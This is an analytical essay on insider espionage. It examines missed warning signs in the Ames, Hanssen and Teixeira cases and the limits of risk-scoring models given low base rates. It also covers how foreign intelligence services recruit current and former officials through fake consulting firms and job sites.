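The Air Force inspector general found that people in Jack Teixeira's unit knew he was looking for intelligence and failed to take proper action. There was no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking it, Stars and Stripes (2023) reports, but some of them knew of as many as four questionable incidents. A smaller group had a fuller picture and deliberately withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact.

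The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members*, 2023). It fired some of them, relieved the wing's commander, and suspended other commanders. The Air Force reassigned the intelligence group's work to other units. This response was much harsher than the CIA's. It makes staying silent riskier, but it may also encourage people to report every oddity to protect themselves.

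### Where the information stopped

In the Ames case, different offices had different pieces of information. The CIA's security office had memos about his drunkenness at two Christmas parties in the 1970s, but his supervisors apparently never learned of them. The medical staff who counseled him about alcohol did not ask the security office or his managers for more information. At the FBI, headquarters files showed nothing unusual about Ames's meetings with a Soviet official, but the Washington field office had records of many contacts that he had never reported.

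Some of these divisions exist for good reasons. Shaw and Sellers list privacy rules among the obstacles, along with poor communication between agencies, contractors, police and health-care providers. Employees might never see a counselor if they knew that everything they said would be passed to the security office. But medical privacy does not explain why the managers in Mexico City did not tell the managers in Washington about a drunken scene at an embassy.

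Managers also passed difficult employees on to one another. One senior officer saw Ames's posting to Rome as a good way to move a weak performer out of headquarters. In 1990 the head of the Soviet division forced him out of the division, and he found a place in the Counterintelligence Center, which needed an experienced officer. By then he ranked third from last among about 200 officers in his group. The CIA still put him on a promotion panel, which gave him access to the personnel records of a whole grade of operations officers. The FBI sent Hanssen to the State Department because the job was "out of the mainstream".

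Transferring a troubled employee solves the old manager's problem. Because that manager preferred not to put the trouble in writing, the new manager receives a nearly clean file and treats the next incident as the first. The Army similarly ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Chelsea Manning and psychological advice not to deploy her.

The CIA trusted its officers too much partly because it had earlier suspected too many of them. James Angleton, its counterintelligence chief from 1954 to 1974, had suspected almost every Soviet source and the officers who recruited them. The CIA fired some officers without adequate justification and later compensated several of them. The backlash made looking for spies an unpopular career and helps explain why, a decade later, managers were slow to look for a spy among their colleagues.

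Trust also determined when the agencies used the checks they had. The FBI would look at its computer records, and the CIA would request bank statements, only after someone raised a suspicion, so the checks depended on colleagues who were willing to speak.

### Why colleagues stay silent

PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center, found in reports published in 2003 and 2005 that people hesitated to report a colleague's drinking or marital trouble but said they would report a clear security breach. Their hesitation is understandable, since most people who drink or divorce are no threat and could lose their clearance if reported. But it makes volunteers harder to stop, because drinking and marital trouble may be visible months before someone offers secrets, and there may be no clear breach to report until the espionage itself.

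People may also overestimate their own willingness to report. Hanssen's subordinates in New York saw that he mishandled classified information but did not tell his superiors. One of Ames's subordinates in Rome suspected that he was hiding some of his meetings with a Soviet official. She searched the office database and concluded that he was, but told no senior manager. Both cases involved breaches of security rules rather than personal troubles.

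Coworkers may stay silent about warning signs, according to Shaw and Sellers, because they fear ruining someone's career, expect retribution, or believe that management favors the person. The last two reasons are especially likely when the troubled employee is the boss, as Ames was in Rome and Hanssen in New York. A fourth reason applied in Teixeira's unit, where people did not trust the security office to respond proportionately.

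Another obstacle is a fixed idea of what a spy looks like. During the 1991 background check on Ames, a coworker said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. When the interviewer asked him to explain, he took the remark back and said that Ames had the wrong profile for a spy, though he still didn't trust Ames as a colleague.

People did report both Ames and Hanssen, so silence only partly explains why the warning signs were missed. The colleague who reported Ames kept sending investigators details, including what Ames had spent on landscaping and his kitchen. Wauck reported Hanssen, who was married to his sister. Telling staff to report more will produce more reports, but employers also need people who can sort and check them.

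Most coworkers can report only that something seems wrong, because they usually don't know what an insider is planning. In a study of insider attacks in banking and finance by Marisa Randazzo and colleagues, which Shaw and Sellers cite, someone other than the insider had specific information about the plans in 31% of the attacks. Those people included coworkers in 64% of such cases, or about 20% of all the attacks (0.31 × 0.64). The share is probably lower for espionage, since a spy has more reason to keep quiet and usually needs no help from coworkers.

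### When the response makes things worse

The CIA's handling of Edward Lee Howard was almost the opposite of its handling of Ames. It hired Howard in 1981 and prepared him for a posting in Moscow by telling him about operations there, including details that identified several sources. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, and the CIA abruptly dismissed him. He grew more bitter over the following year and decided late in 1984 to retaliate. Investigators believe he met the KGB in January 1985, three months before Ames made his offer.

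After the CIA dismissed Howard, he could no longer learn new secrets, but he still remembered the old ones. He also no longer saw colleagues every day who might have noticed how angry he was. But keeping him could have been worse, because he might have gone to Moscow and betrayed far more. The case is stronger evidence against how the CIA dismissed him than against its decision to remove him.

The information officer in Shaw and Sellers's article likewise hacked a company that had good reason to remove him, and he blamed the way its security staff had treated him. An aggressive interview can humiliate someone who is already under strain, and it gives them someone to blame.

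Shaw and Sellers also report that, in one study, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of critical infrastructure computer systems. The figure suggests that employers should not treat an employee's last day as the end of the risk. It does not show that dismissal causes sabotage, because employers tend to dismiss people who are already angry or breaking rules, and it does not include how many dismissed employees leave quietly. Sabotage also differs from espionage, since someone who wants to hurt a former employer may have no interest in finding a foreign buyer.

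The Howard case also complicates the Senate Intelligence Committee's advice after Ames. The committee wanted managers to record misconduct, offer counseling and, if the problem persisted, dismiss the officer. It recommended suspending employees with alcohol problems until a professional found them fit to return. Under such rules, the CIA would have dealt with Ames much earlier. But the rules could also make colleagues more reluctant to report a friend's drinking and lead the drinker to hide it, much as Ronald Pelton quit the NSA to keep it from learning of his bankruptcy. Research on treatment and support could examine how an employer might set limits without driving people away.

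### How much of this is hindsight?

Readers of these reviews already know who the spy was, but the investigators had many other people to consider, several of whom looked suspicious. Shaw and Sellers concede that warning signs often seem obvious in hindsight, but they write that the failure is "rarely simply a matter of overlooked or ignored visible clues". They add that nobody has firmly established a way to predict who will do harm.

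The Ames inquiry supports their caution. In 1988, a year before the tip about Ames, someone reported another employee of the Soviet division for spending far more than he or she earned. The investigator who later handled the Ames tip spent about a year on that case and found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames's colleagues said that he had married into money, an explanation that had just proved true of somebody else. Even Ames's Jaguar looked less suspicious after the credit union confirmed that it had lent him $25,000 toward the price.

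Ames's drinking did not set him apart either. Ames said the counselor told him that many officers in the operations directorate had worse problems. In a related search for a spy, the investigator looked at 90 employees, listed ten suspects, and complained that nobody stood out among "so many problem personalities". When the CIA and FBI finally examined the 198 people who had known about the betrayed operations, they put 29 on a priority list, based partly on "vibes". Ames was on every investigator's list, but some investigators suspected others more.

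The search for Hanssen shows how badly such judgments can go wrong. The FBI squad pursued an innocent CIA officer who had sometimes behaved suspiciously, and became convinced that he was the spy. It produced a 70-page report and asked the Justice Department whether he could be prosecuted, although several senior FBI managers doubted his guilt. If the FBI had never identified Hanssen, a reviewer might have listed the officer's behavior as warning signs that the CIA had missed.

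Hindsight may also have affected the criticism of Ames's polygraphs. In June 1993, FBI examiners reviewed his 1986 chart and saw deceptive responses that the CIA had not recorded. The FBI was already investigating Ames intensively by then, so the examiners may have found what they expected to find. A fairer test would have mixed his chart with those of loyal officers and hidden the names. It is also hard to say that a polygraph would have caught Hanssen, since Ames passed two while he was spying.

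One way to allow for hindsight is to ask whether a decision would still look like a mistake if the employee had turned out to be loyal. By this test, it was not a mistake to miss that Ames's divorce and debts would lead to espionage, or that Hanssen's cold manner concealed it, because many loyal people also divorce, fall into debt or seem cold.

Other failures would have been mistakes even if none of these men had given away secrets. The CIA decided to move Ames to a less sensitive job but did not do it. Requesting his bank records in 1989 would also have been reasonable, given a detailed tip, a $540,000 house with no mortgage on record, and the deaths of several agents whose cases he had known. If he had been innocent, the records might have shown where the money came from, as the earlier inquiry had done for his colleague. The FBI should have recorded Hanssen's security breaches, which,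 according to the inspector general's report, did not necessarily mean that he was a spy but did make him unfit to handle sensitive information. The people in Teixeira's unit had a duty to report what they saw.

Correcting these mistakes would not have prevented every offer. Hanssen first volunteered in November 1979, eight months after he joined a counterintelligence squad in New York and before most of the breaches that his colleagues noticed. A complete file could not have stopped him then, but it could have kept him out of the jobs that gave him so much to sell in 1985 and 1999.

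## Can the model identify a future volunteer?

The reviewers who studied Ames and Hanssen knew from the start who the spy was. A security office trying to prevent espionage has to pick out the few people who will later offer secrets from everyone who has access. The critical-path model can help only if future volunteers score clearly higher than their colleagues before they do anything wrong, and few loyal employees score as high.

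### The pilot study

In a small pilot published by the model's developers, employees in good standing scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. The model predicts this order. The developers called the results preliminary and promised a full report, but no fuller study appears to have come out since 2022.

They gave the averages without the size of each group or the spread of scores within it, and the spread greatly affects how many employees in good standing would be wrongly flagged. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and an office sets its cutoff low enough to catch 90% of offenders. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 points, the cutoff wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the employees in good standing. If it is 20 points, the cutoff flags 29% of them.

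The developers scored the offenders from archives, after investigators had examined the offenders' lives. The fuller files may have raised these scores, as with Ames's score. A fair test would use only what the employer knew before the offense, and the scorers would not know how each case ended. The developers don't say whether their pilot met either condition.

The middle group's score is even less informative. People usually come under investigation because someone has noticed concerning behavior, which itself adds points, so they would probably outscore their colleagues even if none of them ever harmed anyone.

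In a second pilot, the developers scored individual offenders several times and found that their scores rose as the act approached. But files also grow with time, which could raise scores. Without scores for loyal employees over the same number of years, nobody can tell whether the rise was unusual. An independent team should repeat both pilots because the developers' firm sells training in the model.

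Even an accurate score would be hard to interpret at present. Arnold's 82 and Ames's 163 are far above the offenders' average of 51.7, so either the pilot used a different version of the scale or these two famous cases are unusual. To interpret a score of 60, a security officer needs to know which scores are typical in that workforce. The developers have begun to collect such figures for one organization and say that others will need their own.

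### Twenty spies among 1.2 million people

Espionage has a very low base rate, meaning that it is rare in the population as a whole. Wilder reports that 1,220,678 top secret clearances were active in 2015. In 1984 and 1985, two peak years, the authorities arrested 20 people for espionage.

Suppose 20 people with top secret clearances will spy, and a test catches 90% of future spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These error rates are invented and generous for a psychological test.

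spies found = 0.90 × 20 = 18

innocent people flagged = 0.05 × 1,220,658 ≈ 61,000

Only about one flagged person in 3,400 would be a spy. If 60% of the 18 spies were volunteers, as in Herbig's recent cases, that would be about 11 people. The model does not yet separate volunteers from recruits, although its developers would like it to.

A flag raises the odds that someone is a future spy 18-fold, from one in 61,000. But someone would then have to look into the 61,000 loyal employees the test wrongly flags, and the CIA took about a year to look into one, the employee whose spouse had inherited money. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could wrongly flag only 18 people in the whole workforce, or about one in 68,000, and no interview or questionnaire is likely to be that accurate.

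Scoring would also occupy about 200 people full time for a year, even with the shorter index at 20 minutes a person.

### Testing only people already under inquiry

A smaller share of the flags would be false if an office scored only people someone has already raised a concern about. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, including 10 of the 20 future spies, which is probably optimistic. The same test would find nine spies and wrongly flag about 50 other people.

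The 5% error rate is probably too low for this group because loyal employees under inquiry look more like offenders than their colleagues do. A rough calculation from the pilot's averages, assuming a standard deviation of 12.5 points in every group, shows the difference. A cutoff that caught 90% of offenders would wrongly flag about 5% of employees in good standing. It would also flag about 24% of the people referred for investigation, most of whom are presumably innocent.

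| | All top secret clearances | Under inquiry, 5% error | Under inquiry, 24% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,220,678 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Future spies among them | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Spies found | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 61,000 | about 50 | about 238 |
| Spies among those flagged | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 27 |

One in 27 is still far better than one in 3,400, and an office could reasonably look into 247 people. But it never scores the other 10 spies, because it scores people only after a colleague raises a concern, and nobody has raised one about them.

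The test does best in a case like Shaw's anonymous email, where the offense is known and there are ten suspects. If exactly one of them is guilty and the error rate is 5%, someone the test flags is guilty about two times in three. The offense has already happened, however, so the test can't prevent it.

### How experts combine warning signs

A score can also fail because it combines the signs badly. Greitzer (2022) describes the expert studies he ran with Purl and other colleagues. Groups of 8 to 35 researchers and practitioners rated the threat from 202 individual signs on a scale from 0 to 100 and ranked 57 invented employees, each showing one to three signs.

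The researchers then tried to reproduce the experts' rankings with formulas. Counting the signs accounted for 26% of the variation in the rankings. Adding up the ratings accounted for 48%, and a Bayesian model, which revises a probability with each new sign, accounted for 53%.

Adding up the ratings failed to predict how the experts ranked two of the invented employees. One was self-centered (rated 59), callous (56) and manipulative (67), for a total of 182. The other was manipulative (67), worked unusual hours on a work computer (35) and had made failed attempts to use computer privileges (78), for a total of 180. The experts ranked the second employee 14th most worrying out of 57 and the first only 47th. They may have seen the first employee's three traits as one unpleasant personality, and the second employee as someone who was trying to gain access to something.

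This is evidence that the critical-path model's mostly additive scoring rule does not describe how experts think. However, even a formula that matched their rankings perfectly could be wrong about future spies.

The studies also provide little information about private crises. The researchers used 17 signs to examine whether concern fades with time. Concern generally declined slowly, and it was less likely to decline for personality traits than for other signs. The stressful events on the list were all from working life, such as a bad evaluation, a missed promotion or a dismissal, and did not include divorce or debt.

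### The spies nobody caught

Experts, including the model's developers, learn about spies mainly from those the authorities have caught, a limitation the developers acknowledge. If spies with visible troubles are easier to catch, studies of caught spies will overestimate how common those troubles are among all spies.

For example, suppose 100 people spy, and 50 of them have visible troubles. The authorities catch 30 of the troubled spies and 10 of the others, so 75% of the spies in custody had visible troubles, compared with 50% of all spies. A test that detected every troubled spy and none of the rest would seem to detect 75% of spies if it were judged only on those in custody, but it would detect only half of all spies.

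Investigators can make this bias worse by using the signs to decide whom to investigate. They then find mostly spies who show the signs, which seems to confirm that the signs work. MITRE adds that many supposed indicators come from a single case and nobody has checked whether the behavior was common among other people.

### Ana Montes

The model's developers name Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analyst who spied for Cuba, as someone it could miss. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how Cuba recruited her in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student. A fellow student working for the Cubans apparently knew that she opposed American policy in Latin America, and introduced her to an intelligence officer. She was already a spy when she joined the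 DIA the following year, so watching for a crisis that might change her loyalties would not have identified her in the 16 years before the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

Montes acted from conviction and said she would have refused payment. Her supervisors gave her top ratings, she beat a polygraph, and she memorized secrets so she never had to carry documents past the guards. One counterintelligence official told the inspector general's team, "We only really catch the dumb spies," and attributed her arrest to luck.

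Her file did contain a few signs. When she left the Justice Department, an official suggested that her opposition to the war in Nicaragua made her disloyal. In 1991 she admitted she had made false statements when she applied to the DIA, and a security reviewer renewed her access despite some remaining doubts about her honesty. In 1996 a colleague reported a concern, but the agency found too little to pursue. She also kept to herself, and coworkers nicknamed her "la otra", the outsider.

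An analyst could assign points for all of this, including an earlier violation and poor social skills, but many loyal employees must have accumulated as many points in 16 years.

Personality is no easier to score. Officials who studied the case after her arrest attributed her decision partly to an immature, self-serving personality. They also described her as professional, self-assured and respected. A scorer who knew about the espionage would probably give more weight to the first description, but her supervisors had seen only the qualities in the second.

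The Cubans approached Montes, so we can learn little about volunteers from her case. It mainly shows that someone who chose a side before being hired and then behaved carefully gives few of the signs used in the model.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch, who did volunteer, was an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values, and offered classified information. ClearanceJobs reports that The Washington Post identified the country as Germany.

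An undercover FBI agent posing as that government's representative then took over the correspondence. Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk, often spending 40 to 60 minutes on each, and smuggled out the notes in his socks and lunch box. He left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park on May 1. He asked for citizenship and said he did not need money, though he would not refuse it. The FBI arrested him on May 29, when he was 28.

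He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, to transmitting national defense information, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* cites the Justice Department for its account of the plea. His sentencing is set for January 27, 2027, and he could receive life in prison.

The published accounts mention no debt, divorce or failure at work. That doesn't prove he had no such troubles, because prosecutors had little reason to look for them. Under the model, his political distress could instead count as social identity stress, which is the conflict between an employer's policy and an employee's deepest beliefs. That classification explains the case after the fact but would hardly have helped anyone find him. If 30% (an invented figure) of people with top secret clearances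 strongly opposed an administration, that would be about 366,000 people.

Treating dissent as a warning sign would also do harm. Montes told an investigator in 1986 that she had a constitutional right to criticize American policy. She was correct, and loyal critics could say the same. She became much more careful about what she said after that interview, and an agency that scored political opinions would teach its other employees to be more careful too.

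Laatsch's job gave him another advantage. He told the undercover agent that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him without his noticing, because they would first have to change his access to the files. He also thought he could avoid the "stupid mistakes" that other people under investigation made, but he had already made one in his first email. He had attached photographs of his identity cards that hid his name and face but left enough visible for the FBI to identify him.

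Laatsch was exposed because the foreign government told the United States about his offer, not because of a risk score. ClearanceJobs compares him to Jonathan Toebbe, who offered Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020 and was also reported by the Brazilians. Both men might have gone undetected for much longer if they had written to a government that wanted to keep their offers secret. The suspicious copying at Laatsch's desk came weeks after his offer, so a colleague who noticed it could have limited the damage but not prevented him from volunteering.

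### Ranking concerns and offering help

The base-rate objection applies to one of the developers' own aims, because they describe the model as implicitly a screening tool and want it to predict insider acts. Defenders can reply that nobody should use it to screen a million people, and that its purpose is to help an office decide which existing concerns to deal with first and what kind of help to offer. The developers give this reply some support, since they call it a working model, advise people to use it alongside other evidence, and give high priority to finding steps that would take someone off the path.

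The case for using the model to guide help is fairly strong. An employee with debts and a drinking problem needs help whether or not he would ever sell secrets, and a list of stressors and mitigators may prompt a manager to offer it. A mistaken flag does little harm if it leads to a meeting with a debt counselor, but much more if it leads to a suspended clearance. Employees who expect a suspension will hide their troubles, as Pelton did. Greitzer similarly recommends focusing on staff well-being rather than taking a punitive approach that resembles law enforcement.

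Help also makes the model harder to test. Wilder points out that an organization can hardly count the cases in which it recognized a problem early and dealt with it. A high scorer who gets help and never offends looks like a false positive, even though the help may have prevented an offense.

Ranking people who have already caused concern is harder to defend on present evidence. It requires that those with higher scores be more dangerous than others in the group. The pilot compared the group's average score with the averages of two other groups, which does not show whether this is true.

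An agency could check this by taking several hundred referrals from ten years ago and having analysts score each file as it stood on the day of the referral, without knowing what happened next. Hardly any of those people would have become spies, so the agency would have to see whether the high scorers later committed common security violations more often than the others. It would also have to record who received help in the meantime.

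## How do foreign intelligence services find people in trouble?

A model too inaccurate to protect an agency could still help a foreign recruiter. A security office that scores its employees has to find a handful of future spies among a million people, and then investigate everyone it flagged by mistake. The recruiter's task is easier because he needs only one person to agree, and if he misjudges someone online, the usual result is an unanswered message.

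Shaw and Sellers suggested scoring foreign officials as possible agents. They say case officers could update the scores regularly to see how changes in a target's life affected his prospects as a source, but they report no trial of the idea. A recruiter would also have less information to score than an employer, since he has no personnel file and no reports from the target's colleagues.

Val LeTellier, a former CIA officer who recruited about a dozen sources overseas, used a similar method without a score. According to his essay *Red Flags Reimagined* (2023), many of these people had already decided, consciously or not, that they would do anything to better their situation. LeTellier looked for signs of this predisposition, then waited for a critical event that would move the person to act. The critical-path model has the same order, with the critical event as the stressor. But the essay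 covers only people who agreed. Others may have had the same signs, gone through the same kind of crisis and turned the CIA down, so the signs may be less reliable than they seemed.

### Making a crisis worse

Some recruiters deliberately make a target's troubles worse, the "ripening" that Wilder describes. After he agrees to spy, handlers keep exploiting the same weaknesses so that he continues. Nobody seems to have counted how often recruiters worsen a target's troubles, and a count would be difficult because the target may never learn that a new friend contributed to them.

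A recruiter has to know about a crisis before he can aggravate it. Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist who volunteered in Berlin, helped East Germany find vulnerable people after he deserted in 1985. The East Germans resettled him and had him transcribe intercepted conversations of American military and embassy staff. From these he worked out people's responsibilities, attitudes, relationships and personalities. When he thought someone was vulnerable, he wrote an assessment of that person's situation and recommended how to approach them.

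Carney claimed that the East Germans seemed to prize this work, though he may have been boasting. It is still a fairly clear example of a service searching for vulnerable people. The East Germans were listening to these people because of where they worked, so the search began with people who had access.

### Dickson Yeo's fake consultancy

Jun Wei (Dickson) Yeo was a Singaporean doctoral student who recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence. He pleaded guilty in July 2020. The Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which he accepted as true, describes his methods in detail.

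Yeo himself had started by accepting paid writing work. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He later realized that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for the operatives.

In 2018 one of the operatives told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the name of a prominent American firm and received more than 400 résumés. By his account, 90% came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He forwarded the ones he thought an operative would find interesting.

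Yeo also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested valuable access. After he contacted some of them, the site began recommending others. He checked these recommendations almost every day and later told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction. The court record doesn't indicate that the site's software picked out people in distress.

Yeo chose people for their access and then looked for distress. His Chinese contacts advised him to find out whether targets were unhappy at work, had money troubles or had children to support, and whether they got on well with him. The Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison* describes the same sequence. The statement of offense describes three of his recruits.

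| Recruit's job | How Yeo found him | Trouble he confided | What he did for Yeo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian on the Air Force's F-35B aircraft program | Networking site | Money | Wrote a report and explained the implications of Japan's buying the F-35 |
| Army officer at the Pentagon | He answered the job advertisement | Trauma from tours in Afghanistan | Wrote a report on the American withdrawal from Afghanistan for at least $2,000 |
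| State Department employee | Networking site | Money and unhappiness at work | Wrote a report on a cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000 |

All three men had troubles, but prosecutors presented them as examples, and the statement doesn't give the number of people Yeo approached or the number who refused. It also doesn't specify when the troubles occurred or how serious they were. Money worries and dissatisfaction at work are common, and the first and third men may not have been in crisis.

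The State Department employee was also worried about his approaching retirement. After writing the report, he had a new worry that he could hardly discuss with his employer: he feared he could lose his pension if his superiors discovered that he had given Yeo information. A recruiter may not need to meddle in someone's private life to make it worse, because a first small breach of the rules can be enough.

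Yeo planned to tell the Army officer that he worked for China and to ask for classified information. An operative had offered Yeo more money if he could turn the officer into a permanent source. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019 to make the request, but the authorities arrested him at the airport before he could ask.

### Michael Schena

Michael Schena, a State Department employee with a Top Secret clearance, worked on Caribbean affairs. Published accounts of his case mention no personal crisis. According to FBI agent Adam Meredith's 2025 *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint*, someone who claimed to work for an international consulting company messaged Schena on social media on April 11, 2022, and asked whether he would like to work with them. Schena replied that he was interested. Meredith describes a first successful payment of $500 that May. About six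 hours later, the contact asked Schena to resend "pictures" at a higher resolution. In June, Schena emailed the text of an internal document after removing some of the markings that showed it was sensitive.

Schena kept going even though he believed he was dealing with the Chinese government. In August 2024 he met a stranger at a hotel in Peru who gave him $10,000 and a phone, according to the Justice Department's *Department of State Employee Sentenced for Transmitting National Defense Information*. That October he used the phone at work to photograph and send at least four documents classified as Secret. He photographed seven more in February 2025, but FBI agents seized the phone before he could send them. On September 4, 2025, a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

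Court records quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man sentenced 4 years for selling classified documents to Chinese agents* (2025) list more than 90 online transfers in the name of the man's wife between May 2023 and February 2025. The transfers totaled over $37,000, or roughly $1,700 a month, and the government conceded that it still did not know the full amount he had received.

The federal prosecutor for the district blamed "selfish avarice". None of the affidavit, the sentencing announcement and ALXnow's report mentions a debt, a divorce, an illness or a setback at work. Prosecutors did not need such troubles to prove the crime, so Schena may have had some that went unmentioned, and a small regular income would suit someone with monthly bills. But the public evidence suggests that the recruiter found a man with access who was willing to take money, and it gives no sign that anyone looked for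 a crisis first.

### Layoffs and fake firms

Approaches on professional networking sites were common well before the recent American layoffs. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FDD Uncovers Likely Chinese Intelligence Operation Targeting Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees* (2025) collects figures from European services. German intelligence reported in 2017 that China had used LinkedIn to target at least 10,000 Germans. The French figure from 2019 was more than 4,000 people on LinkedIn and other networks, and the British figure from 2023 was more than 20,000. These totals count people approached, most of whom may never have replied.

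The layoffs greatly increased the number of former American officials looking for work. About 212,000 federal workers had left their jobs by late January 2026, according to a civil service nonprofit's figures cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026). The Defense Department lost the most, about 61,000.

On February 6, 2025, soon after the layoffs began, an advertisement titled "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees" appeared on the Washington page of the classified advertising site Craigslist. The foundation, a Washington think tank, traced it to five supposed companies whose websites shared a server owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Four of the five appeared to be fake, one of which had copied part of its website from a New Jersey roofing company. The shared server and other technical traces are good evidence that one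 operator in China ran all five sites. The evidence that the operator worked for Chinese intelligence is weaker, because it rests mainly on the resemblance to cases like Yeo's.

Researchers at the foundation later found a second network, which dated to 2021. In May 2025, one of its firms advertised for a remote policy analyst at more than $8,500 a month, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). By February 2026, Max Lesser, who led the research, had identified more than 100 other websites that used similar tactics.

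Lesser could not tell how many people these sites had persuaded to share anything sensitive. In one known approach, a firm offered to pay a former senior State Department official for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela, weeks before US forces captured the country's president. The official recognized the danger and later spoke to Nextgov/FCW anonymously to warn others.

Nextgov/FCW also counted at least five cases in 2025 in which prosecutors charged current or former government personnel with passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services. In each of the previous three years, typically only one or two similar cases became public. But several of the alleged offenses had begun by 2024, and some as early as 2022, so the 2025 layoffs cannot have prompted them. The rise may partly reflect more active prosecution.

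### Official warnings

In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* that foreign services, particularly China's, were posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former officials. The signs it lists include unusually high pay, flattery and pressure to move quickly to another messaging service. That November, the Army's intelligence chief sent a similar warning to more than a million people. An earlier Army message had described offers of $1,000 for a two-page paper.

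MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued an alert to Parliament on November 18, 2025. The Speaker of the House of Commons told members that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale" (Associated Press, 2025). MI5 named two profiles that it believed belonged to genuine headhunters working for Chinese intelligence (The Nightly, *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn*). If so, a target who checked whether the recruiter was a real person might have been reassured. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication" (PBS, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*).

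In June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published a joint bulletin called *Safeguarding our secrets*. It describes how Chinese military intelligence officers advertise for foreign policy and defense analysts, then rank the résumés by the applicant's likely access to sensitive information. Applicants first write a trial report on a broad subject, and the supposed client then asks for more privileged material. They receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report.

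The same month, the Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 websites for fake consulting companies, the first dating from November 2023. The people behind the websites had used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and advertised on several hiring and freelance platforms. They denied that any foreign government was involved. The FBI believed they were acting for China "wittingly or unwittingly", and it is unclear whether anyone gave them classified material, KVIA reports.

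### When the target makes the first move

The Five Eyes agencies also noticed that recruiters used to write to their targets on LinkedIn but increasingly post advertisements and let the targets write to them, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

These cases blur the line between volunteers and recruits. The Army officer who answered Yeo's advertisement made the first contact, as a volunteer does. But he was much closer to a recruit, because he was offering to work for a consultancy and Yeo never told him that a foreign government would read his reports. Schena began as a recruit, since he received the first message. By October 2024 he was sending secrets to people he believed were Chinese agents, as a volunteer does, although he had never looked for a buyer.

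Aldrich Ames counts as a volunteer because he made the offer to the Soviets, but his job as a recruiter had given him an unusual way to reach them. In an interview quoted by Wilder, he said he made contact through a Soviet embassy officer whom he was already meeting, with the CIA's approval, to judge whether the man might be worth recruiting.

An advertisement also lets the target decide when to make contact. A recruiter who writes to a target chooses the moment himself, but he can leave an advertisement up for months until someone answers. The applicant answers when he needs work, perhaps because he has just lost his job or fallen behind on the mortgage. As with a volunteer, the timing depends on his own troubles, so the recruiter can benefit from a crisis he knew nothing about.

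Researchers who classify spies by who made the first contact would count these applicants as volunteers. The share of volunteers could then rise even if no more people set out to betray secrets. A better classification would record separately who made the first contact, who first suggested handing over secrets, and when the insider realized who was receiving them.

The distinction also matters for prevention. A warning about fake employers may stop an applicant who has no wish to spy, but a volunteer learns nothing new from it. The warning has to reach applicants early. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from NZSIS, New Zealand's security service, notes that by the time people realize the job is not legitimate, they have often shared information they would otherwise have withheld.

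### Are recruiters looking for distress or access?

Most of the official evidence is about access. The Five Eyes bulletin describes ranking applicants by access and does not mention debt, divorce or unhappiness at work. New Zealand's service says that recruiters target people "because of their access". Lesser told Cybersecurity Dive that China's past efforts typically focused on people with access to sensitive information. The FBI gave a similar description to Nextgov/FCW, quoted in Government Executive (2025), and added that adversaries also look for technical experts in business and academia. But the agencies may leave what they know about recruiters' interest in private troubles out of a public warning, so the bulletin's omission of such troubles is only weak evidence that recruiters ignore them.

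The U.S. Coast Guard has provided the best official evidence that recruiters seek out people in difficulty. It reported intelligence that agents from China, Russia and other countries were interested in recently fired probationary workers, as well as people with clearances. At least one foreign agent had instructions to post a job on LinkedIn and track federal employees who marked themselves "open for work". The Craigslist advertisement and the advice Yeo received are further evidence. In the April 2025 notice, American officials also told employers to give departing staff easy access to mental health, financial and career support, which suggests that they thought hardship made people easier to recruit.

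Both networks of fake firms predated the layoffs, though. In the first network the foundation identified, two firms had registered their web addresses in March and May 2024, and the second network was even older. The operators were probably already looking for people with government experience and changed one advertisement when the layoffs made many more of them available.

Their interest in laid-off workers still suggests that they look for more than access, since a dismissed official can no longer open new files. Financial need is one attraction, but there are others. Former officials remember a good deal, no longer need an agency's approval for outside work, and have an innocent reason to answer a job advertisement.

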